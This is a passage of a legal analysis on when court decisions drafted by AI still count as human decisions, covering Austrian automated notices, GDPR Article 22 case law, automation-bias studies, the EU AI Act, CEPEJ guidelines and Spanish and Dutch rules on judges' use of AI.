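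Hardly anyone would do this over €300, so for small claims it would make more sense for an independent body to test the model once, on many typical files, and publish the results along with the files and the version tested. The parties to a case would then need only the record of what the model received and produced in their dispute. Spain had no independent supervisor for programs like BOSCO, which was one reason the Tribunal Supremo gave the code to a foundation that could examine it.

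## How much a human must do for a decision to count as human

Austrian courts have argued since 1980 about whose decision it is when a computer prints an official notice. A notice (*Bescheid*) is the formal act by which an authority decides an individual case, such as a fine or a permit. The early disputes were about signatures, but the same question arises today when a judge signs a machine's draft.

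### Austria's computer notices

On 18 June 1980 Austria's Constitutional Court decided a case about a computer centre that worked for municipalities (VfSlg 8844/1980). According to Zußner's *Austria* (2026), the court held that authorities may use computers as they use outside typists, but each notice must be traceable to the will of the body that the law empowers to decide. The responsible official can meet this requirement by approving each printout or by approving the program in advance. Advance approval can cover thousands of notices that no official reads, but it is valid only if the program leaves the people who operate the computer no discretion.

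The court went further in VfSlg 11.590/1987, decided on 16 December 1987. According to the Austrian government's explanatory notes (*Erläuterungen*) to a 2026 bill, the court held that the constitution does not require a notice to have a signature or name an official, or even to originate in a particular person's mental process. But the authority named on the notice must actually have caused it and must be able to exercise a "determining influence" on the automated process.

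The Vienna police used a computer to issue two orders fining a driver 400 schillings each. He paid, then sued to recover the 800 schillings because nobody had signed the orders. In *TE Vfgh Erkenntnis 1988/2/26 A23/87* (1988), Austria's Constitutional Court (Verfassungsgerichtshof) dismissed his claim, holding that the orders were valid because they could be attributed to an authority.

The Supreme Administrative Court refused to follow. Its April headnote, *RS Vwgh 1988/4/25 87/18/0124* (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 1988), leaves open what the constitution permits but requires a signed original until parliament legislates that notices need no signature. A headnote from February of that year, reproduced by JUSLINE, explains that if nobody has to approve a notice, nobody can tell which official is running the administration, superiors have no one to instruct, and a state that pays damages for a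 wrong decision has no one to recover them from.

These objections concern responsibility more than thought, and the court later relaxed its position for decisions that required little thought. In *RS Vwgh 2011/11/24 2008/15/0205* (2011), the Verwaltungsgerichtshof refers to a 2006 ruling on surcharges for late tax payments. An official's general influence on the process was enough for these surcharges because the law leaves almost no discretion over them. For other tax notices, an official has to cause each one.

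Parliament has now passed the provision that the court asked for. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* that the National Council passed an amendment to the general law on administrative procedure on 23 September 2026, with the ÖVP, SPÖ and NEOS in favour and the FPÖ and Greens against. The Federal Council approved it on 8 October, according to APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). The new section 18a lets authorities issue written notices without an official's approval, whether the system follows fixed rules or uses AI.

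The government therefore had to define in its notes where human decisions end. A notice is fully automated if a machine generates its content and no official checks and confirms it before it goes out. This is so even if officials carry out spot checks or an official started the process by entering data. If an official comprehensively examines the content of a machine's draft and then confirms it by an act of will, the notice still counts as a human decision. This is one of the clearest official definitions in the four countries, although "comprehensively" is open to a wide range of interpretations.

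Anyone who receives a fully automated notice can have it cancelled by objecting, without giving reasons, and an official then decides the case. To keep its determining influence, the authority must also ensure that the system is sufficiently traceable, test it beforehand, be able to intervene, and carry out continuing checks. *No human required*, by the digital rights group epicenter.works, calls these measures ordinary IT governance and argues that they avoid the question of whether anyone has a determining influence on a language model at all.

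The criticism is persuasive. When an official approves a rule-based program, its results in every future case are in principle fixed, so it makes sense to say she wanted them. The Austrian government concedes that this reasoning does not simply carry over to machine learning, and accepts as sufficient a documented test phase and enough information for a well-founded forecast of what the system will do. An official who approves a language model on that basis has accepted an error rate but has not approved the particular notice that turns out to be wrong.

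None of this lets Austrian courts automate judgments. Zußner reports the prevailing view that under Articles 83 and 87 of the constitution a human must adjudicate and technology may only assist. According to the government's notes, the written decision of an administrative court must also show which judge or judges made it, because the parties have a right to their lawful judge. An office can act through any official it authorises, and its head can settle a class of cases in advance, but a judge who approved a program for all future rent disputes would be making a general rule, which is not a judge's job, rather than deciding the cases.

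### Article 22, element by element

Under data protection law, whether a decision counts as human depends on whether a person had any real influence on it. The Austrian courts of the 1980s instead considered to whom the decision belonged. A tax surcharge can therefore be the authority's own act under Austrian law and still be a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

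Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Only human beings have this right. A company cannot invoke it, whether it is the landlord in the rent dispute or an airline in a dispute with a passenger.

There must also be a "decision". The preamble to the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and a judgment that fixes a debt at €300 is clearly one too. A timeline of the emails normally is not, because it settles nothing by itself. In court, the required effect is rarely in doubt, since judgments are meant to have legal effects, whatever the amount.

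Most disputes are about the meaning of "solely". A literal reading would let any controller (the body responsible for the processing) avoid the rule by having an employee press a button. The EU's data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines they revised in 2018, which require human involvement to be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, but most later case law supports the same interpretation.

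Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions when a contract requires them, when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. A state court has no contract with the parties, and someone who needs a judgment can hardly consent freely, so in practice a court would need a statute. The German payment order fits the exception for decisions authorised by law quite well, since a statute provides for machine processing and the debtor can reach a judge by objecting. No statute in the four countries authorises a machine to decide a contested claim.

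When an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires at least that the person can obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. It does not mention decisions authorised by statute, and the Austrian government, in its notes, treats it as doubtful how far the same minimum applies to them. But the EU Court of Justice had already named all three rights in *SCHUFA* among the safeguards such a statute must contain, and Austria's new objection procedure provides them anyway. Article 22(4) sets stricter conditions for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, which would matter in a case like the Munich one about a mentally ill woman's gifts.

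### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the result to banks and shops. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights it gave to different facts as a trade secret. It also said that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The data protection authority of Hesse took no further action, so she sued in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU Court of Justice whether the score itself falls under Article 22.

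On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract (C-634/21). The Court read "decision" broadly enough to cover the calculation of a probability, and relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. It also reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. The bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it because it had not made the decision.

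The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the bank in this case had drawn strongly on the score and whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

Under the judgment, the decision is made at the step that determines the result, even if a person acts afterwards. If a bank's refusals follow from a score, the decision has already been made when an employee signs the letter. The Court gave no threshold for when a decision-maker "draws strongly" on a score. It is enough that the result follows the score in almost all cases, and presumably not enough that the score is one factor among many. Most court software would fall in the wide range between the two.

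### Job seekers in Austria and drivers in Amsterdam

Two weeks after *SCHUFA*, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling within a single institution. *SCHUFA* itself involved two separate companies, so on its own it could be read as a rule against using a supplier to avoid responsibility.

The Austrian employment service built a system that estimated each job seeker's prospects from data such as age, sex, education, health and previous jobs. It rated prospects as high for people with more than a 66 percent chance of finding about three months' work within seven months, and as low for people with less than a 25 percent chance of finding about six months' work within two years. Everyone else fell into a middle group, on which the service meant to concentrate expensive training. Counsellors saw the result and could change it.

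The data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December, reasoning that the counsellors made the final decision. The Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside on 21 December 2023 (Ro 2021/04/0010). It held that, after *SCHUFA*, the counsellors' formal authority to make the final decision did not settle whether Article 22 applied, and it sent the case back for the lower court to determine how far their assignments in fact depended on the calculated value. Zußner, writing in early 2026, notes that Austrian courts and authorities have disagreed on the Article 22 question, and still cites the 2023 ruling as the most recent.

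Guidelines that tell counsellors to think for themselves are weak evidence that they do. It would be more useful to know how often counsellors changed a classification, how long appointments lasted, and whether counsellors had to justify moving someone into a more expensive group but could accept the automated classification without giving reasons.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced a similar problem on 4 April 2023, eight months before *SCHUFA*, in three cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing platforms Uber and Ola. According to Biber, the court treated the following processes as automated decisions: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, scoring the probability of fraud, and deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud.

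The deactivations are the closest to a judge's signature, because people were involved. Uber's software flagged suspicious patterns, and a specialised team reviewed them before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the district court was satisfied with this because at least two members of the team had to agree. The appeal court considered the team's involvement little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what the reviewers had examined, what qualified them to judge it, or that they had spoken to the drivers.

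The burden of proof largely explains why the Amsterdam court could reach a result while the Austrian court sent its case back. Uber held all the evidence about its reviewers and lost because it did not produce enough of it. A party who suspects a judge of signing a machine's draft is in nearly the opposite position. Courts presume that a judge has done her work unless something concrete suggests otherwise, as the German cases on search warrants show. There are reasons to trust a judge more than a platform, including her oath and independence, but the presumption is less secure when a system can supply the finished text.

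### Explaining a score and protecting a secret

If a decision is solely automated, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice explained what that means on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her finances inadequate in an automated assessment. The agency cited trade secrets and disclosed little about how it had reached that result.

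The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data to produce her result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula or a description of every step would not suffice. It could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the outcome, for example whether she would have got the contract with a higher income.

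Trade secrets do not automatically override the right. The company has to submit the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case. National law cannot exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, which Austria's data protection act tended to do.

Comparing the outcomes of the court's model with and without the email of 3 January would also suit the rent dispute. The requirement to explain what was "actually applied" is harder to meet, because a language model's account of its own reasoning may leave out factors that affected its output.

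The procedure for handling secrets is awkward to apply to courts. In an ordinary case, a neutral body examines what the company wants to keep secret. But if the landlord asked the court for information about the court's own software, the court would both owe her the information and weigh her interest against the supplier's secrets. A higher court or a special supervisor would be better suited to weigh them.

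Courts also have an odd incentive to show meaningful human review, because the duty to explain the logic applies only to decisions covered by Article 22. A court that shows such review owes the landlord no explanation under this provision, so she has to rely on the judge's reasons and on the right to be heard.

### How far the GDPR reaches into courts

The GDPR applies to courts. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (C-268/21, 2023), the EU Court of Justice confirmed that the regulation covers even an order to produce documents as evidence in a civil case. A judge who enters a landlord's emails into a language model is processing personal data and needs a legal basis for doing so.

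Article 55(3), however, bars data protection authorities from supervising courts acting in their judicial capacity, and the Court of Justice reads that phrase broadly. In a 2022 Dutch case (C-245/20), a court had let a journalist see documents from a case file. The Court of Justice held that even this was part of the court's judicial role, because outside control over such choices could affect the independence of judges. An authority like the one that banned the Austrian job-seeker system therefore could not ban a judge from using a drafting tool in a pending case.

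The data protection authority might still have a role where the work is not judging. If a ministry used old case files to train a model, it would be hard to call that judging, although no court is known to have decided the point. Member states can also set up supervisors within the judiciary, such as the General Council of the Judiciary in Spain and the procurator general at the Supreme Court in the Netherlands. For most litigants, the practical remedy is to raise Article 22 of the GDPR in the case itself or on appeal. Article 23 also allows national law to restrict the right in order to protect judicial independence and court proceedings, as long as the restriction is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of the right.

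Criminal cases fall under Directive 2016/680 rather than the GDPR. The directive covers data processing by police, prosecutors and criminal courts. Its Article 11 requires states to prohibit solely automated decisions with an adverse legal effect unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least human intervention. Consent is not an exception. The text does not expressly guarantee a right to state one's view or contest the decision, though defendants have both rights under criminal procedure. States implement the directive through national statutes, and Zußner notes that Austria's statute essentially repeats the directive's wording.

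Article 22 is therefore weaker in court than its case law on credit agencies might suggest. It is useful to judges mainly because it has produced a detailed account of what counts as human involvement, which constitutional law lacks.

### How readily people follow a machine

Whether a judge's review can be meaningful depends partly on psychology. There is little direct evidence on judges who work with drafts from a language model, and no known experiment measures how often European judges accept a wrong draft. The closest studies differ in who took part and what the machine gave them.

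The best evidence on real judges comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, and is fairly reassuring about automation bias. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 arrests in which chance determined whether the judge saw a computer-generated risk assessment before deciding on bail. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the recommendations alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made, with or without them, so the judge was not simply obeying the tool. However, the tool produced only a few scores from a short list of factors, such as age and earlier convictions, and the result may not hold for a tool that writes two persuasive pages.

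Public officials do not always defer to software. In a 2023 study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 1,345 Dutch civil servants received advice on a personnel decision that supposedly came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the advice when it was attributed to the algorithm than when it was attributed to the expert.

Experiments that plant errors in the machine's advice are less reassuring. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use AI, six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Their diagnostic accuracy averaged 73 percent, against 85 percent for the doctors who got correct advice. The comparison does not show how either group would have done without advice, and diagnosing a patient is different from deciding a court case.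 But these were professionals who knew that the model could err and were free to ignore it.

Whether people see a system's advice before or after forming their own judgment seems to matter. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, Agudo and colleagues (2024) had volunteers in Spain judge defendants in invented criminal cases with the help of a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgment. The participants were not judges, but the finding agrees with older work on anchoring, the tendency of a number someone has just seen to influence their judgment. In a 2006 German experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, legal professionals rolled loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of three proposed 5.3 months on average, and those who rolled nine proposed 7.8.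 They knew that dice have nothing to do with guilt, whereas a figure from a court's own system looks far more relevant and might well have a stronger effect.

Human review can fail simply because it is skipped, even when a court's procedures include it. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later explained that an intern had used ChatGPT and a law clerk had used Perplexity, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. These two incidents don't show how often this happens.

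The studies suggest that judges resist crude scores fairly well, but that people are more likely to miss errors when they see the advice first. They do not support the claim that people always defer to machines. Using AI to decide cases combines an early proposal with fluent reasons, and nobody has properly tested that combination on judges.

### The judge who signs nearly every draft

Suppose a judge handles 1,000 air passenger claims a year. For each claim, a system reads the file and drafts a decision with reasons. She changes the outcome in ten cases and signs the other 990 drafts unchanged. Who is deciding these claims, the judge or the system?

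She follows the proposals in 99 percent of cases, which is at least as close to always as the banks' "almost all". If *SCHUFA* applied directly, each proposal would therefore itself be a solely automated decision about the passenger. It would be unlawful without a statute authorising it, whether or not the passenger complained.

But the analogy has weak points. A bank sees a score and cannot check what it is based on, while a judge has the whole file. The Court also worried that nobody would owe the woman an explanation, but a judge must give reasons in any event. Most importantly, a bank may refuse a loan for its own commercial reasons, so near-perfect agreement with a score suggests that the bank is simply following it. The same agreement between a judge and a program is weaker evidence, because the law often allows only one correct result. If a flight arrived five hours late and the airline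 offers no excuse, a careful judge and a decent program will both award compensation.

The rate of agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the drafts were wrong. A court could estimate this by having other judges decide 100 of the files, chosen at random, without seeing the drafts. If they differ from the system in one case, the judge's ten changes in 1,000 are about what one would expect. If they differ in eight, she should have changed around 80 and probably missed most of the mistakes. Judges also disagree with each other, so two should decide each file to help separate the system's errors from ordinary differences of opinion.

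The same 99 percent would be harmless if she used the system only for drafting and chose each outcome herself before it wrote anything. The figure would then show only that the system words her decisions well. The relevant figure for Article 22 is how often she adopts an outcome that she did not choose.

The rulings and experiments suggest several signs that, together, could show that a human really reviewed a decision. The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight and Spain's requirement of "effective human control" set no numerical minimum for that review, and a fixed quota of corrections would be absurd.

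| Sign | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The judge recorded a provisional outcome before the draft appeared | The result came from her | She may type in a guess to unlock the draft |
| She opened the documents on which the case depends | She could test the draft against the file | She may not have read what she opened, or may have read it on paper |
| Her time on the case fits the size of the file | She had a chance to examine it | An experienced judge needs less time for a familiar problem |
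| She changes outcomes about as often as judges who decide without drafts would | She notices wrong proposals | A small sample shows little |
| She found errors planted in drafts for closed cases | Her way of checking works | People are more careful when they expect a test |
| Departing from a draft costs her no more effort than accepting it | The system leaves her free | Freedom to disagree does not prove that she thought about it |

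The first sign is probably the most useful, because it deals with anchoring directly and produces a record at the moment that matters. A court can establish the last sign by examining the software. If she can accept with one click but must fill in a form to reject, the design favours accepting the machine's output, much as it would for a counsellor at the employment service.

Collecting this information could threaten judicial independence. A ministry that knew how many minutes each judge spent on a file, or how often she overruled the system, could use those figures to put pressure on her. It would be safer for the courts to keep the records, publish only totals, and open the record of a single case only when a party has grounds to challenge it.

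Real review also reduces the time the machine can save. If the judge spends 15 minutes reading each file before she looks at the draft, 1,000 claims take her 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. A court that plans its staffing on two minutes per case is assuming that she will not read the files.

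## Rules on how judges may use AI

The EU's AI Act binds Spain, the Netherlands, Germany and Austria, but its main duties for court software do not apply yet. The Council of Europe's guidelines are more specific about judging but are not binding. Spain lets its judges work from AI drafts under certain conditions, while the Netherlands keeps AI out of individual cases. Germany and Austria have few binding rules specifically on judges' use of AI.

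### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, bans a few practices, places strict duties on "high-risk" systems and leaves most others largely unregulated. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and its point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers a tool that a clerk uses on the judge's behalf.

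Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system or puts it into service under their own name. The provider must manage risks, check the training data, write technical documentation and build in automatic logs. A court that uses the system is a "deployer" and has fewer duties, but a judiciary that builds its own drafting tool is both provider and deployer. Under Article 25, a court administration can also take over the provider's duties if it uses a general chatbot for judging, a purpose the chatbot's maker did not intend.

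A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. Article 6(3) names four situations in which this exception can apply. In the rent dispute, they might look like this:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves the result of finished human work, for example by polishing the language of reasons that the judge has already written.
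- It detects patterns in earlier decisions or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed assessment unless a person properly reviews the result. It could point out that the judge usually allows 20 percent for a cold flat.
- It prepares an assessment, for example by indexing the file or translating a letter.

Under the EU AI Act, a court AI system that profiles people is never exempt from the high-risk category. The provider itself assesses whether its system is exempt and must document that assessment. Under recital 61 of the Act's preamble, systems for purely ancillary work, such as anonymising judgments, are not high-risk.

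It is hard to say whether research use is high-risk. Point 8(a) mentions researching the law, yet a search for judgments on broken heating also looks like preparation. A timeline of the emails is preparation too, but it can change the result if it omits the tenant's notice. In their presentation *Generatieve AI als onderzoekstool binnen de rechtspraak*, Van den Hurk and Klaar (2026), a Dutch appeal judge and a legal adviser, interpret the high-risk rules as not applying if the AI neither establishes facts nor applies legal criteria to them, and the use poses no significant risk of harm. On that reading, a case-law search is exempt, and a timeline is exempt only as long as the judge doesn't treat it as a finding.

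The second exception covers drafting tools that improve the prose of reasons a judge has already written. It does not apply when the judge enters only "10 percent", because there are no finished reasons to improve and the system itself has to connect the facts to the law. A tool that does this is probably high-risk, though no court has ruled on the question.

A system that proposes the outcome is clearly high-risk. The wording is less clear for a system that decides alone, because point 8(a) covers systems that "assist" a judicial authority. A court is unlikely to read the Act as excluding such a system, since it would be absurd to regulate the more dangerous system less strictly. The wording suggests that the drafters assumed a human judge would decide. Recital 61 is not itself a prohibition, but it states that AI may support judges' decision-making power but should not replace it, and that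 final decision-making must remain "a human-driven activity".

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules mostly ensure that a judge is able to review a draft, so the judge who signs 990 of 1,000 drafts unchanged could still be using a system that fully complies with Article 14.

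Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a court bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The court must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's duty to explain the logic of a solely automated decision, this duty still applies when a judge has reviewed the draft. There is an exemption if the provider can rely on an exception in Article 6(3), so the classification of a tool may become the main point of dispute.

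Article 26 contains two further duties that would help a party. A court must tell people that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, and it must keep the system's logs for at least six months. The logs could show what the judge entered and when the draft appeared, but many appeals take longer than the six-month minimum.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In February 2026, *La UE impulsa en 2026 una profunda reconfiguración de la economía digital* (Padín Vidal, 2026) described changes to the EU's AI rules as proposals. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on the same classification, so it is unlikely to help the landlord much before then.

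### The Council of Europe's guidelines

The CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) go further than the AI Act on most points that matter to a party. Their summary says that effective access to a human judge "is always guaranteed". The detailed text says only that safeguards *should* guarantee meaningful access to a human judge and prohibit the total automation of judicial decisions. The prohibition matters because a right of access alone could still allow fully automated decisions.

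The guidelines are not binding, so the landlord could not have a judgment overturned merely because the court ignored them. CEPEJ advises the Council of Europe's member states but cannot make law for them, and it describes the text as practical advice for authorities and judicial professionals. The guidelines could still gain some indirect influence, since the European Court of Human Rights sometimes cites non-binding Council of Europe texts when it interprets Article 6, as it did in *Ástráðsson*.

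CEPEJ would not let courts delegate decisions, legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence to generative AI. A judge need not justify departing from an AI suggestion and may opt out of receiving them. Developers should not try to make the systems as persuasive as possible, which is a rare attempt to limit automation bias at the design stage. The parties have a right to know which elements of a judgment AI helped to produce. This right applies whether or not the tool is high-risk, unlike the right to an explanation under Article 86.

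The guidelines propose introducing the technology in three phases:

1. Courts begin with administrative support, such as extracting names and amounts from documents or answering simple questions about procedure.
2. They then use AI for hearing minutes, routine orders and comparisons of the claim with the defence.
3. If the earlier phases go well, they add case-law research and summaries. At the most advanced stage, the system may propose drafts in highly standardised procedures.

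Suitable cases for pilots include payment orders, small claims and standard fines, if all the evidence is in documents. Many air passenger claims would qualify. In cases about fundamental rights, children or imprisonment, AI should provide only technical support. Courts should also not give it cases that need a new interpretation of the law.

Some of the guidelines' advice is hard to reconcile. They recommend that courts not delegate legal reasoning, yet a draft that incorporates the relevant case law contains a good deal of it. The advice is consistent only if a judge who analyses the case and reviews the draft does not count as having delegated the reasoning. The guidelines also give judges a right to opt out of suggestions, but elsewhere recommend that judges should not have to activate the system and that procedural law should determine its use in advance. Finally, they recommend using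 only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making. Read literally, this excludes today's language models, the main subject of the guidelines.

Practice also differs from the advice. CEPEJ prefers tools built for courts and under public control. In October 2025 it surveyed its network of national correspondents, and 33 of 43 countries replied. Of these, 46 percent confirmed that their courts used generative AI, and 74 percent of that group named standard products such as Copilot or ChatGPT. None reported using it to estimate legal outcomes.

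### Spain's rules on AI drafts

Spain has the most detailed rules of the four countries. Royal Decree-law 6/2023 distinguishes two kinds of court automation. Article 56 covers automated acts, which a system produces without human intervention in the individual case. It allows them for procedural steps and simple decisions that need no legal interpretation, such as numbering the pages of a file, issuing copies or declaring a judgment final. Article 57 covers assisted acts, which are AI drafts that have no effect until the competent person validates them. The system may produce a draft only when the user wants one, and the user must be able to change it freely.

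Spanish law allows full automation only where no legal interpretation is needed. A judge cannot decide how much a cold flat is worth without interpreting the law. A claim over a flight that arrived five hours late comes closer to qualifying if the airline offers no defence, but a judgment on it still applies a regulation to facts, which goes further than declaring an existing judgment final.

The decree-law does not specify how closely a judge must read the draft. The General Council of the Judiciary (CGPJ) addressed this in *Instrucción 2/2026*, adopted on 28 January 2026 and effective two days later. The Instruction is binding because Spain's organic law on the judiciary obliges judges to follow the council's instructions on using technology.

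Judges may use only AI systems that the justice authorities or the CGPJ provide, and the CGPJ audits the authorities' systems. The one exception is that, for study and preparation, a judge may use a private tool to summarise, translate or analyse material from publicly available sources. The judge in the rent dispute could ask ChatGPT to summarise a published judgment on heating failures, but could not paste in the tenant's email.

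Judges may use an official system to search for law and case law, organise and analyse the contents of a case file, and produce outlines, summaries and internal working drafts. They may not use these drafts to decide anything or as a substitute for writing the judgment themselves. The Instruction also forbids using AI to profile people or predict their behaviour unless a law expressly authorises it.

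The central principle is non-substitution, which means that AI may never replace judges in making decisions, assessing facts or evidence, or interpreting and applying the law. A separate principle requires human control that is "real, conscious and effective".

Point seven then allows draft judgments on the following conditions:

- The draft comes from an official system.
- The system generates it only when the judge wants it, and the judge can change all of it.
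- The judge reviews and validates it personally, completely and critically.
- The judge alone remains responsible for the decision.

Article 57 requires only validation. The main addition to it is the requirement of a complete and critical review, which at least formally bars judges from signing a draft after a quick look.

But the Instruction does not require the judge to decide the outcome before asking for a draft. Suppose she requests a complete draft before opening the file, then reads the file and agrees with the proposed 10 percent. On a strict reading, the system has assessed the facts and applied the law, which the principle of non-substitution forbids. On a lenient reading, her complete review makes the decision her own. The strict reading fits the principle better but is harder to reconcile with the permission to use drafts at all.

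The Instruction also bans using results that influence a judge's freedom of judgement, even indirectly. That would cover anchoring, but a judge who reads a proposed figure usually can't tell how much it has affected her. The ban may be more useful to designers of court software than to a disciplinary body.

Spanish judges have raised this problem. In the *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial, Volumen VII* (Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano, 2026), published by a judges' association, Montalbán Losada warns that help with drafting can turn into delegation without the judge noticing. Piñeiro Vilas proposes extending judicial independence to cover "cognitive independence", which includes a judge's real ability to form her own view. This broader idea describes the danger of an early draft better than the traditional idea of independence, which mostly concerns pressure from other people.

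Point seven also states that an AI draft is never an automated decision. This is true of a draft nobody has signed, but the provision cannot determine whether a judgment is a solely automated decision under the GDPR, because a Spanish instruction cannot change EU law, and under *SCHUFA* a proposal can itself be the decision.

The Instruction does not require a judge to tell the parties about using an AI draft, although the previous month's CEPEJ guidelines give them a right to know. A Spanish judge can therefore follow every rule in the Instruction without the landlord ever learning that AI wrote the two pages she is reading.

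These rules will soon matter in practice. According to the Instruction's preamble, Spanish authorities are developing several projects to produce draft judgments, and the CGPJ has already reviewed one for the commercial courts. The CGPJ also wants to supervise court AI under the AI Act itself, rather than leave this to a government agency. According to a contributor to El Derecho's *Uso indebido de la IA en resoluciones judiciales y actos procesales*, a bill to give this role to the CGPJ's data protection directorate was before parliament in 2026.

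### The magistrate who left the prompts in

In the best-known Spanish disciplinary case, a provincial court magistrate uploaded the case documents to ChatGPT and used it to draft the judgment. The magistrate forgot to delete the prompts from the final text.

According to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026), Ricardo Gonzalo Conde, who brings disciplinary charges at the CGPJ, argued that the judgment only appeared to have reasons and that the magistrate had evaded the duty to judge. He proposed a fifteen-day suspension and a €501 fine. The prosecutor's office saw no disciplinary offence and asked the council to close the case.

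Zol FM's *CGPJ multa a juez por usar ChatGPT en una sentencia* reports that the council, by a majority, fined the judge €1,000 for the serious offence of improperly disclosing information learned in office. The Portugal Post's *European Courts Draw Hard Line* (2026) also stresses that the offence was the disclosure, not the use of AI as such.

Reports differ on when the judge was fined. The OECD's *Spanish Judge Fined for Using ChatGPT to Draft Judicial Sentence* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, dates the fine to 27 April or earlier, but apd.cat described the case as undecided on 16 May. The apd.cat article probably describes an earlier stage of the case, and the November forum in El Derecho treats the case as closed.

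Under the organic law, suspension is a penalty for very serious offences, while fines for serious ones range from €501 to €6,000. The magistrate received a fine near the bottom of that range. The majority may have chosen the lesser offence because it was easier to prove, though this is an inference from the outcome and not the council's stated reasoning. It is easy to prove that someone uploaded a file to a private company's service. To find that the magistrate had evaded judging, the council would have had to establish whether the magistrate had reached their own decision, and prompts left in a text do not necessarily show that. Spanish law also has a very serious offence for judgments that lack reasons altogether, but a text by ChatGPT at least appears to contain reasons.

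The case therefore gives little guidance on machine drafting. If the magistrate had used an official system in the same way, there would have been no improper disclosure to punish, but the doubt about who had judged the case would have remained. The Instruction only partly fills this gap, because it creates no disciplinary offences. A judge who validates an official draft without reading it breaches point seven, but the council would still have to find an offence in the organic law that covers this conduct.

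The OECD entry, whose summary is AI-generated, adds that the magistrate had not informed colleagues. Spanish provincial courts usually decide in panels. If the other members of a panel don't know that ChatGPT wrote the draft, they may trust it as a colleague's work and check it less carefully.

### The Dutch ban and RechtspraakGPT

The Dutch Council for the Judiciary forbids judges and clerks from using commercial AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to van den Hurk and Klaar. The reasons, according to internal documents released with de Rechtspraak's *Verantwoord en innovatief* (2025), are that the supplier of a consumer tool processes everything staff enter, and that the judiciary cannot check whether confidential data leak or whether someone uses the tool for high-risk work. The judiciary also switched off Microsoft's Copilot, because neither the judiciary nor Microsoft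 could yet meet the AI Act's requirements.

On 10 December 2025 staff received RechtspraakGPT instead. They may not use it for case documents or judicial decisions. It runs on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and is not connected to the internet or the judiciary's databases. After a course of about 15 minutes, employees can use it to summarise policy documents, shorten anonymised minutes, rewrite texts in plain Dutch and draft short announcements.

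On 18 December 2025, the Raad voor de rechtspraak (the Council for the Judiciary) said in reply to a freedom of information request that judges assess cases without AI (*Woo-besluit 2025-037*). Only one other AI system was in use at the time, a tool that removes personal details from judgments before publication. The council has no authority over the Supreme Court, so its reply does not cover that court.

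The Dutch approach is easier to police than the Spanish one because a ban on entering case documents doesn't depend on how carefully a judge reads a draft. With the ban, the judiciary also avoids high-risk uses already, although the EU's high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027. But judges have a much weaker system at work than the ones they can use at home, which makes unauthorised use more tempting.

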